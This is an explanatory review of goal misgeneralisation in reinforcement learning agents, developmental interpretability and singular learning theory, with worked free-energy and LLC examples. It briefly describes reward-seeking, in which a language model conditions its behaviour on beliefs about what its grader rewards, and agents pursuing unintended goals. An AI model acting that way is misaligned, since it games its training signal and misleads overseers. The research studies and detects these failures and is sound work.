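# Tracking what an agent learns during training: developmental interpretability and causal interventions

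## What an agent can learn in training, and how one could tell

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. Engineers let the network act in an environment, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the network's parameters so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. The result is an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps. Its score measures how well it does in the situations that training contained, but quite different internal rules can produce the same behaviour in those situations, so the score is not enough to identify what the agent has learned. Researchers use two families of methods to tell such rules apart. Developmental interpretability measures how structure forms inside the network during training. Causal interventions change one thing in the network or its training, while holding the rest fixed, to see what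 depends on it.

In the best-known illustration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates many different levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

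The agent may have learned to move right, to head for the wall, or to seek the coin by relying on its usual position and ignoring its image on the screen. All three rules fit the same run and earn full reward in training. To test the wall explanation, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right, so its actions were not aimed at the wall. The experiment does less to exclude a coin-seeker that looks in the wrong place, since a rule that locates the coin "as far right as possible" would produce the same run.

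The training method uses two components, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

Success rates can easily hide all this, because an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent of this kind got the relocated coin in 55.50% of levels, and an agent trained in the standard way got it in 59.13%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

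### Policy, reward and regret in a smaller game

A simpler game makes it possible to quantify the same ambiguity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses an 11-by-11 grid containing a mouse (the agent) and a piece of cheese. The network's parameters set the policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action. For instance, a mouse with cheese to its left might step left with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 on the step that reaches the cheese and 0 on every other step.

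Later rewards count for less. If the mouse arrives after T steps, its return (the discounted total of its rewards) is γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, arriving in 5 steps gives a return of about 0.66 and arriving in 10 gives about 0.39. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's return, so a mouse that takes 10 steps when it could have taken 5 has a regret of about 0.27 on that level.

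Suppose the cheese always appears in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then produce the same moves in every level, and both have zero regret. If the designers instead let the cheese appear anywhere in the grid in a fraction α of levels, a mouse that goes to the corner can lose return only in those levels. The maximum return in a level is 1, so the mouse's regret is at most α, or 0.02 when α is 2%.

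Penalties of that size can still matter. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. But in their maze experiments, where the cheese's position varied within a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. How much variety an agent needs seems to depend on whether the variety clearly separates the two goals.

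### Goal misgeneralisation

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. This can happen even when the reward function is correct. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) describe how goal misgeneralization can arise in any learning system. Training selects parameters by their score on the training data. If two settings of the parameters score equally well there but produce different behavior elsewhere, which one training arrives at depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some rules more readily than others) and on accidents such as the parameters' random starting values.

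In one of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, it shared the world with an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot despite receiving repeated negative rewards, which it could observe. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of goal.

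Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for goal misgeneralisation. They compute the probability of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did, under two mixtures of policies. The first is a mixture of goal-directed agents, p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), where R ranges over possible reward functions and η(R) is the prior weight of each. The second is a mixture of "devices", policies that follow fixed rules without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low but the behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. In a small gridworld, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means more probable), so it counted as goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route and failed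 from new starting points scored 72 and 69, so it did not count as goal-directed. The researchers concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to define.

Shah and colleagues use a looser criterion. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not its network represents any goal internally. The same behaviour can therefore be consistent with several goals. Both definitions concern what an agent does, so neither identifies the internal rule that produces its behaviour.

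### Environment, goal and training process

An agent can learn how its environment works, such as that lava kills or how far a jump carries. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues ask whether an agent without an explicit model of its world can go further and learn to plan, choosing actions by predicting and evaluating their long-run consequences. An agent can also learn what to pursue, such as the coin or the right-hand end of the level. And it can learn how its training works, including which levels come up, who or what chooses them, and what gets scored.

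Knowledge of the training process is easy to overlook because an agent can act on it without representing the process. A mouse that always runs to the corner acts on a fact about its training levels, but its network doesn't have to represent levels or the people who designed them. More capable systems may also act on beliefs about their training. For example, a language model can condition its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency that *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking.

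These kinds of learning can be hard to tell apart. An agent that moves right to reach a coin may be pursuing coins and believe that the levels place them on the right, or its goal may only be to move right. Telling these apart is harder when the agent sees only part of its environment and must act on a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given its past observations and actions, because a mistaken belief can then look like a mistaken goal.

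Training on more varied levels can remove a mouse's preference for corners, but it may not change a reward-seeker, which also scores well on the new levels as long as it correctly predicts what the grader rewards.

### Where developmental interpretability came from

To follow learning as it happens, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at successive moments in training. Comparing an agent across training can reveal stages that someone examining only the final agent would miss. In a game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which regrew more slowly the fewer were left. The agent acted at random early on. Later it chopped trees even when only one to three remained, and it cleared most of its environments completely. It then went through a long stretch of almost no reward before it learned to leave trees alone until about seven had grown.

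Jesse Hoogland and colleagues set out developmental interpretability as a research programme in 2023, after a meeting between researchers in AI alignment and in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the geometry of a model's parameter space affects learning. The name alludes to developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it forms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the programme's central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyse in one fixed checkpoint become easier to understand through the process that produced them. The main motivation came from observations that networks sometimes reorganise abruptly during training. The most influential of these observations concerned induction heads.

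An attention head is a component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. It works together with a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token (a word or word fragment) into the next position. The induction head can then search for a position preceded by A and copy the token at that position.

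*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 models over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4 and then stayed there. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursley" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

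The two changes happened together, but this evidence is correlational, and a common cause could explain it. Perhaps the models learned at that point to combine layers in general, and both changes followed. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired the ability, which they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed induction heads from small trained models, which greatly reduced the ability. They did not do this for their largest models, so the evidence for those is mainly correlational.

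Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, whereas changing when the head can form helps show whether its formation led to the ability. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives an example of a contribution that a test at the end of training could miss. In a fully trained two-layer model, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, those heads had helped reduce the model's errors.

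Sudden changes attracted the programme's founders partly because they are easy to find and narrow down where to look. They also matter for safety, since a test at one checkpoint offers little assurance about the next if an ability can appear in between. Hoogland and colleagues assumed only that enough structure forms this way to make transitions a useful unit of study. Even that is open to doubt, as Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and the jump appeared only in their combined effect. In a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

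Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, distinguishes developmental interpretability, which studies a series of training checkpoints, from behavioural analysis, which treats the model as a black box, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the finished network's weights and activations. Measures used in developmental interpretability include the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates a solution's effective complexity from the shape of the loss or regret around it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, argue that studying a gridworld agent's policy alone cannot reveal some features of its internal development.

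### Four questions and the evidence that answers them

**Is the information present?** Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs). For the mouse, one could record activations in thousands of mazes, label each with the cheese's location, and check whether a probe predicts the location in mazes it has not seen. A powerful probe may score well because of what it learns itself rather than what the network represents, so careful studies also train one on randomly assigned labels and report the difference in accuracy. Even a clear result is correlational, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, because a network can carry information that never affects its output.

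Testing whether a network uses a representation requires a causal intervention. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes such an intervention on a maze agent of the kind Langosco and colleagues had trained. The researchers suspected that certain activations halfway through the network depended mainly on the cheese's location, so they replaced them with activations recorded in another random maze. The agent's behaviour changed significantly if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but hardly changed if it was in the same place. The network therefore used those activations, though the swap alone cannot establish whether they encode a goal or just a belief about where the cheese is.

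Interventions can test whether something is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests sufficiency by adding the directions that training amplified to the original model's activations, and necessity by subtracting target features from the trained model's activations. A null result after subtraction should be interpreted cautiously, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same behaviour by another route.

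Intervening on a finished network cannot show which training experience produced a learned behavior, so researchers vary the training and compare the resulting agents. In another game from Shah and colleagues, agents earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught them. They could also pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes, after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. The short episodes had produced the first agent's preference for shields.

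**Does behaviour depend on a belief about training?** One can test this by changing the belief and measuring whether behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same language model on documents implying opposite grader preferences, then measured how far the copies' behaviour diverged. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so reading its written reasoning, though simpler, could miss the belief.

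## Why theory expects agents to learn in stages

Comparing checkpoints is most useful if training falls into distinct stages. Singular learning theory gives a mathematical reason to expect such stages. Under the theory, a learner with little data settles on a simple solution even when a more accurate one exists. Once it has enough data, it switches to the more accurate one, often abruptly. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models that predict data, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends his results to agents that earn rewards.

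### Many parameter settings, one function

A tiny network that multiplies its input x by a parameter a and then by a parameter b outputs abx. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give 6x, and so does every other point on the curve ab = 6. Larger networks have far more of this redundancy. For example, if every connection leaving a unit has weight zero, the weights entering that unit can take any value without changing the output.

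Classical statistics assumes that each parameter setting gives a different function, and that the loss (the average error on the data) curves upward in every direction from the best setting, like a bowl. Under these assumptions, the plausible settings form a bell-shaped distribution around the best one, and this distribution narrows as data accumulate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this smooth narrowing with the stagewise learning that Watanabe's theory allows.

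In the tiny network, the loss doesn't change along the curve ab = 6. The second derivative in that direction is zero, so the loss isn't bowl-shaped there. Statisticians call models singular if they break the classical assumptions, and regular otherwise.

The classical measure of complexity also fails. For a regular model with d parameters, it is d/2 whichever solution the model has reached. But Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels on n data points with k coordinates each. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain why the solutions that training finds tend to work on new data.

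### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of how much room there is around a solution. For a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, this room is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

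Losses with a single parameter w are enough to see how it works:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

With ε = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. The curve w⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so a range of settings ten times as wide does almost as well as the best one. A solution with a lower LLC needs less precision. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains that once the error is small, halving it takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters.

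With two parameters, the loss w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, which is the classical d/2. If the loss is just w₁², the LLC is only 1/2, because w₂ doesn't affect the loss and so needs no precision. Lau and colleagues' example, w₁²w₂⁴, has an LLC of 1/4. The LLC therefore measures the complexity of the particular solution a network has reached, and two solutions in the same network can have very different LLCs.

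### The free energy formula

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting w instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior φ(w), its probabilities before seeing any data. After n data points, it multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gave the data. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w), where L_n(w) is the average negative log-probability per data point, a standard loss.

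To find where the posterior concentrates, one adds up the weight in a region U of parameter space and takes the negative logarithm. That gives the region's free energy:

F_n(U) = −log ∫_U exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe proved that, for large n and a region around a minimum w*,

F_n(U) ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the total error that the best setting in the region makes on the data, so it grows in proportion to n.

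The second term measures how little of the region fits the data about as well as w* does. If a setting's loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, the exponential makes its weight negligible. The settings within about 1/n of the minimum have a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, by the definition of the LLC, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. For a regular model, λ = d/2, so the term is the classical penalty of (d/2) log n.

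The full formula also has smaller terms. One involves log log n and matters when sets of minima cross, as they do for the loss a²b², which is zero along both axes. The prior contributes only a term that does not grow with n.

### How one solution gives way to another

Suppose a network can reach two solutions. The simple one has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and the complex one has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 20. Their free energies are as follows:

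| Data points (n) | Simple: 0.10n + 5 log n | Complex: 0.05n + 20 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 188 |
| 2,326 | 271 | 271 |
| 5,000 | 543 | 420 |

With 500 data points, the complex solution has 25 fewer units of error but 93 more units of complexity, so the simple one has most of the probability. Because n grows faster than log n, the reduction in error eventually exceeds the added complexity. The complex solution becomes more probable once n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, which here is 15/0.05 = 300, or n of about 2,300.

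The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Between n = 2,000 and n = 2,650, the simple solution goes from over a million times as probable as the complex one to less than a millionth as probable. Researchers call such a shift a Bayesian phase transition. If there are several solutions of increasing accuracy and complexity, the posterior can go through a series of these transitions, and the loss falls and the LLC rises at each one.

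These calculations leave out the smaller terms in the formula. A prior that strongly favours one region can delay or remove a transition.

### From loss to regret

An agent has no labels to predict, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* replaces the loss with regret to apply the theory to reinforcement learning. For a trajectory τ, let g(τ) be the best achievable expected return minus the return of τ. The regret G(w) is the average of g(τ) over the trajectories that a policy with parameters w produces. To turn regret into something like a probability, the paper treats it as a cost and adopts a principle from control theory under which probability is proportional to e^(−cost).

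For an agent, the data points are trajectories, which it produces by acting. Its policy changes during training, so the dataset must record which parameters w_i produced each trajectory τ_i. Ordinary prediction tasks don't require this, because their data come from a source that doesn't depend on the model.

This is a problem when estimating the regret of a new candidate policy. Suppose a mouse chooses between the two routes of the earlier example: left takes 5 steps, and right takes 10 and has a regret of about 0.27. An earlier policy chose each direction half the time, so the average regret in its data is 0.135. A candidate policy that goes left 90% of the time would have a regret of only 0.027, which the plain average does not measure.

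The solution is to weight each trajectory by how much more likely the candidate is to produce it than the policy that did. The left-going trajectories get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the right-going ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average is then half of 1.8 × 0 plus half of 0.2 × 0.27, which is 0.027, as it should be. In general, if q_w(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under parameters w, the estimate of regret is

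G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ_i [q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] g(τ_i)

These ratios are called importance weights. You can compute them without knowing how the environment works. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's, and the environment's probabilities are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. Each weight is then the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied over the steps. The method requires that the earlier policy had some chance of producing every trajectory the candidate could produce.

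Putting the estimate in place of the loss gives the generalised posterior:

p(w | D_n) ∝ exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w)

where D_n is the dataset. It is "generalised" because exp(−nG_n(w)) is not the probability of the data under any model. The choice of an exponential is less arbitrary than it may look, though. Building on a result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, the paper argues that, within a broad family of update rules, only this one gives the same answer whether the learner processes trajectories one at a time or adds up their costs first.

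The paper's main theorem then recovers the free energy formula with regret in place of loss:

F_n(U) ≈ nG_n(w*) + λ log n

The LLC now measures how quickly the set of nearby policies with almost the same regret loses volume as the allowed difference in regret approaches zero. The proof follows Watanabe's, but it needs a more general version of the central limit theorem because the trajectories come from different policies.

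The paper uses this to predict that, during training by gradient descent, regret should stay roughly constant for long stretches and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC should rise at each drop. Its gridworld runs showed both patterns.

### What the formula implies for goals

The formula also suggests how goal misgeneralisation could arise. When the cheese is always in the corner, the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies have equal regret, so the first terms cancel. The posterior then favours whichever policy has the lower LLC, by a margin that grows with more data of the same kind.

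If the cheese is sometimes outside the corner, more data eventually favour the cheese-seeking policy over the corner-seeking one, but this can take a long time. Suppose the cheese-seeking policy's LLC is 100 higher. If going to the corner has a regret of 0.2, the switch happens after about 4,200 trajectories. If the regret is only 0.02, because the cheese is rarely outside the corner, it happens after about 54,500. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can therefore persist because the training data contain little evidence against it.

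This argument assumes that the unintended policy is the simpler one. Levine notes that the theory does not determine whether the solution with the lowest LLC is the one the designers wanted. Finding out which of two policies has the lower LLC requires measuring both.

### Partial observability and the theorem's main condition

The theorem covers partially observable environments. In the paper's set-up, the environment has a hidden state, and the policy chooses each action from the latest observation. The importance weights still work because they depend only on observations and actions.

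However, the theorem requires that an optimal policy almost always receives the optimal return. The paper gives environments with deterministic transitions as an example. Even in these environments, if the starting position is random, an optimal mouse earns less when it starts farther from the cheese. Its cost is therefore always zero only if we compare each trajectory's return with the best return available from the same start.

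Hidden information is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors and the mouse cannot see which. Even the best policy will guess wrong half the time, so its return varies with luck and the condition fails. Many problems in which an agent needs a belief state are like this. A policy that sees only the latest observation also has no memory from which to form such a belief. According to the paper, how to relax the condition is an open question, and going much further will probably take new techniques.

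### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Researchers can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly only in a few special cases, so they usually estimate it by making small changes to a checkpoint's parameters and measuring how much the loss increases. If most small changes barely increase the loss, the LLC is low.

The one-parameter losses show why this works. Suppose one draws random values of w with probability proportional to exp(−cw²), for some large constant c. This is a bell curve with variance 1/(2c), so the average loss of the samples is 1/(2c). Multiplying by c gives 1/2, the LLC. For the loss w⁴, integration by parts gives an average of 1/(4c), and multiplying by c gives 1/4. Lau and colleagues' estimator applies the same calculation to a network:

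estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Here nβ takes the place of c, with β set to 1/log n, which makes the distribution broader than the ordinary posterior. For an agent, regret replaces loss.

Drawing the samples is the hard part, because a network may have millions of parameters. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint w*, it repeatedly changes the parameters by

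Δw = (h/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + κ(w* − w)] + noise

where h is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, estimated from a small batch of data. The gradient term pushes the parameters towards lower loss, and the noise scatters them. The term with κ pulls them back towards the checkpoint, so that the samples describe that solution and not some other one.

For its gridworld agents, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* used a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter. It ran five separate chains of 6,000 steps for each checkpoint, with 4,800 levels per step, which took about five hours on one graphics processor. Four chains are usual for prediction tasks, but estimates of regret are noisier.

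If the pull toward the checkpoint and the noise are both too weak, the sampler may keep training the agent and find policies better than the checkpoint. If the pull is weak and there is too much noise, it drifts to policies that are no better than a generic one. Regret has an upper limit, so it gives little information about these policies, whereas the usual prediction loss keeps rising as a model gets worse. If the pull is too strong, the samples stay so close to the checkpoint that random error hides the difference in regret.

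Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers that only multiply and add. The true coefficients for these networks are known, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For an image classifier, the true value was unknown, so the researchers compared estimates between similar models. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of sampling for a related measure. They report that the step size, nβ and the strength of the pull must be tuned together, and that they did not systematically study how sensitive their results were to these choices. A difference between two checkpoints measured with identical settings is therefore better evidence than either estimate alone.

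The definition of the LLC also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training may be at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Levine points out that the LLC is undefined there, although the estimator will still return a number.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The main objection to this theory is that nobody trains agents by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns probability to every parameter setting at once, so that probability can jump from one region to a distant one. Gradient descent changes a single setting in small steps, so it may never reach a better solution if no downhill path leads there, however much data it gets.

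*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* calls the precise relationship between the generalised posterior and gradient descent "an open challenge". It does show that the two processes have the same objective. Following the gradient of G_n is equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, with importance weights for old data. To compare the two processes, the paper matches n to the number of trajectories the agent has seen, but it predicts only the direction of the changes, not their timing.

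The theorem also does not cover the network used in the gridworld experiments. It requires the policy to be a smooth (technically, analytic) function of the parameters, but the network uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a sharp corner at zero. The experiments test whether the theory's predictions hold beyond the cases it covers.

The general method of developmental interpretability, as Lee and colleagues describe it, is to model training as an idealised Bayesian process, derive predictions from singular learning theory, and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues hypothesised more specifically that when ordinary training moves suddenly between two plateaus, the Bayesian posterior has a corresponding transition between the same regions of parameter space.

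Several results make a connection between training and sampling from a posterior plausible. Ordinary training computes each gradient from a random batch of data, which adds noise. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), training with small steps and small batches approximates sampling from a broadened or sharpened posterior, if the pattern of the noise changes slowly across parameter space. But this describes where training would settle after a very long time. Without the noise, training is plain gradient descent, which does not sample.

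*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) examines how noise moves a network's parameters once the loss has reached zero. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero along both axes. Except at the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the axis where w₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis where w₁ = 0. The valley around the first axis gets wider towards the origin, and random movement tends to carry the parameters into the wider part. Larsson's analysis suggests that they reach the origin, cross to the flatter axis, where w₁ = 0, and stay on it. The same drift towards lower LLCs appears for a very general class of losses.

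Larsson assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of real training, and identifies the likely limiting behaviour without proving that the process converges to it. The analysis also covers only movement between equally good solutions, so it could explain why a network would become simpler during a plateau, but not why it would leave the plateau for a more complex solution.

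Some experimental evidence supports the role of noise. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how much each step continues the previous one). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images, even though most runs fitted the training data almost perfectly.

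The harder problem for the theory is that gradient descent can produce stages without any Bayesian explanation. Levine describes a case in deep linear networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. From a suitable small starting point, a two-layer network learns each pattern in the data separately. If s is the strength of a pattern and a is how much of it the network has learned, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

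where τ sets the time scale. Growth is very slow while a is close to zero, then rapid, and it levels off as a approaches s. Starting from a = 0.000001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at t = 6.9τ and one of strength 0.5 at t = 13.1τ. The loss therefore falls in steps, and the plateaus come from saddle points where the gradient is small.

Stepwise change in regret is thus weak evidence that training resembles Bayesian learning. A simultaneous rise in the LLC is a more specific prediction, but it may not be conclusive either, since a network that adds one pattern at a time could also gain complexity at each step. Levine poses the open problem of finding a version of the LLC that makes sense at saddle points, and proving or refuting that it rises as the loss falls in a deep linear network.

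Other researchers hope to explain such behaviour directly from training dynamics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging from solvable cases like this one, but they acknowledge that no unified theory yet explains why deep learning works.

The objection matters less when researchers use the LLC only to compare checkpoints. Hitchcock and colleagues treat the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model, regardless of how the network got there. An LLC estimate then describes how regret changes around that checkpoint, and its usefulness depends on whether it tracks changes in the agent that researchers can confirm by other means.

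## Measuring internal structure at successive checkpoints

Singular learning theory predicts that an agent's LLC will jump when its regret drops. To test this, researchers estimate the LLC at successive checkpoints and compare the curve with changes in the agent's behavior.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used this method on two small transformers. They smoothed the LLC curve and treated the points where it levelled off as boundaries between stages. Then they looked for matching changes in the network. In a language model with about 3 million parameters, the first stage lasted 900 training steps, during which the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads. The researchers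 found no notable change in the fifth and last stage.

Researchers can use this method without knowing in advance what a network will learn. But the LLC curve only shows when something changed, so they still have to work out what it was, and some changes may be too small to show up. The heads involved in induction began to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The researchers found this by measuring how much the heads' inputs and outputs overlapped, not by using the LLC.

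The LLC also fell at times, as it did between steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the second transformer, which learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Over those steps, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. The usual account of stagewise learning, in which each new solution is more complex than the last, doesn't explain the fall. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they don't offer a full explanation.

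### The cheese gridworld and its three phases

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applied the method to an agent, the mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays put if it hits the surrounding wall. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. The cheese can be in any of the 121 cells and the mouse can start in any of the other 120, so there are 14,520 possible levels.

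The network's input is an image of the whole grid, with separate channels for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Three convolutional blocks process the image by applying the same small filters at every position. Two fully connected layers and a policy layer then turn the result into probabilities for the four moves. The network has about 197,000 parameters and no memory. Because the game is small and has no randomness after the start, the researchers could calculate each checkpoint's regret exactly.

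In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of levels and in a random cell in the other 60% (α = 0.6), and the discount factor γ was 0.98. Training typically went through three phases:

- In the blind phase, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
- In the corner phase, it takes a shortest path to the top left corner, going through the cheese if one of those paths does.
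- In the cheese phase, it takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

In the corner phase, the mouse only moves up and left, so it can reach any cheese that is not below it or to its right. It can therefore reach the cheese in 29% of the levels where the cheese is placed randomly. When the levels with cheese in the corner are counted too, it succeeds in 57.5% of all training levels. If a designer stopped training at this point, the agent would look fairly competent but would go to the corner in the levels where it failed.

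The researchers assigned checkpoints to phases automatically. Each phase corresponds to a set of policies, and a checkpoint belongs to the phase if the distance between its action probabilities and that set is at most 15% of the greatest possible distance. Thresholds between 8% and 16% gave nearly the same transition times.

The timing depended on the levels and on how much the mouse lost by taking longer. Ten wasted steps cost 18% of the return when γ is 0.98, but only 10% when it is 0.99, so a higher γ gives the mouse less reason to stop wandering. A simple formula predicted the start of the corner phase to within about 9%:

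training steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents went straight from the blind phase to the cheese phase, so the corner phase is not necessary for learning to find the cheese.

### Regret falls as the LLC rises

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply. Across 25 runs, the estimate averaged 28.4 in the blind phase. An earlier version of the paper gave averages of about 126 in the corner phase and 328 in the cheese phase, though with much more variation between runs.

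The estimator multiplies the average increase in regret among randomly perturbed copies of the network by nβ, which was 1,000 in these experiments. An estimate of 28 therefore means that the perturbed copies had, on average, 0.028 more regret than the checkpoint, and an estimate of 328 means 0.33 more. No return can exceed 1, so an increase of 0.33 means that the perturbations ruined much of what the agent had learned. The LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small increases in regret, so these estimates are better read as measures of how easily random changes disrupt a policy than as exact values of λ.

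The LLC rose by different amounts per unit of regret at the two transitions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00014), so its curve is not just the regret curve turned upside down. The overall size of the network's weights doesn't explain the LLC's steps either, because it rose smoothly throughout training.

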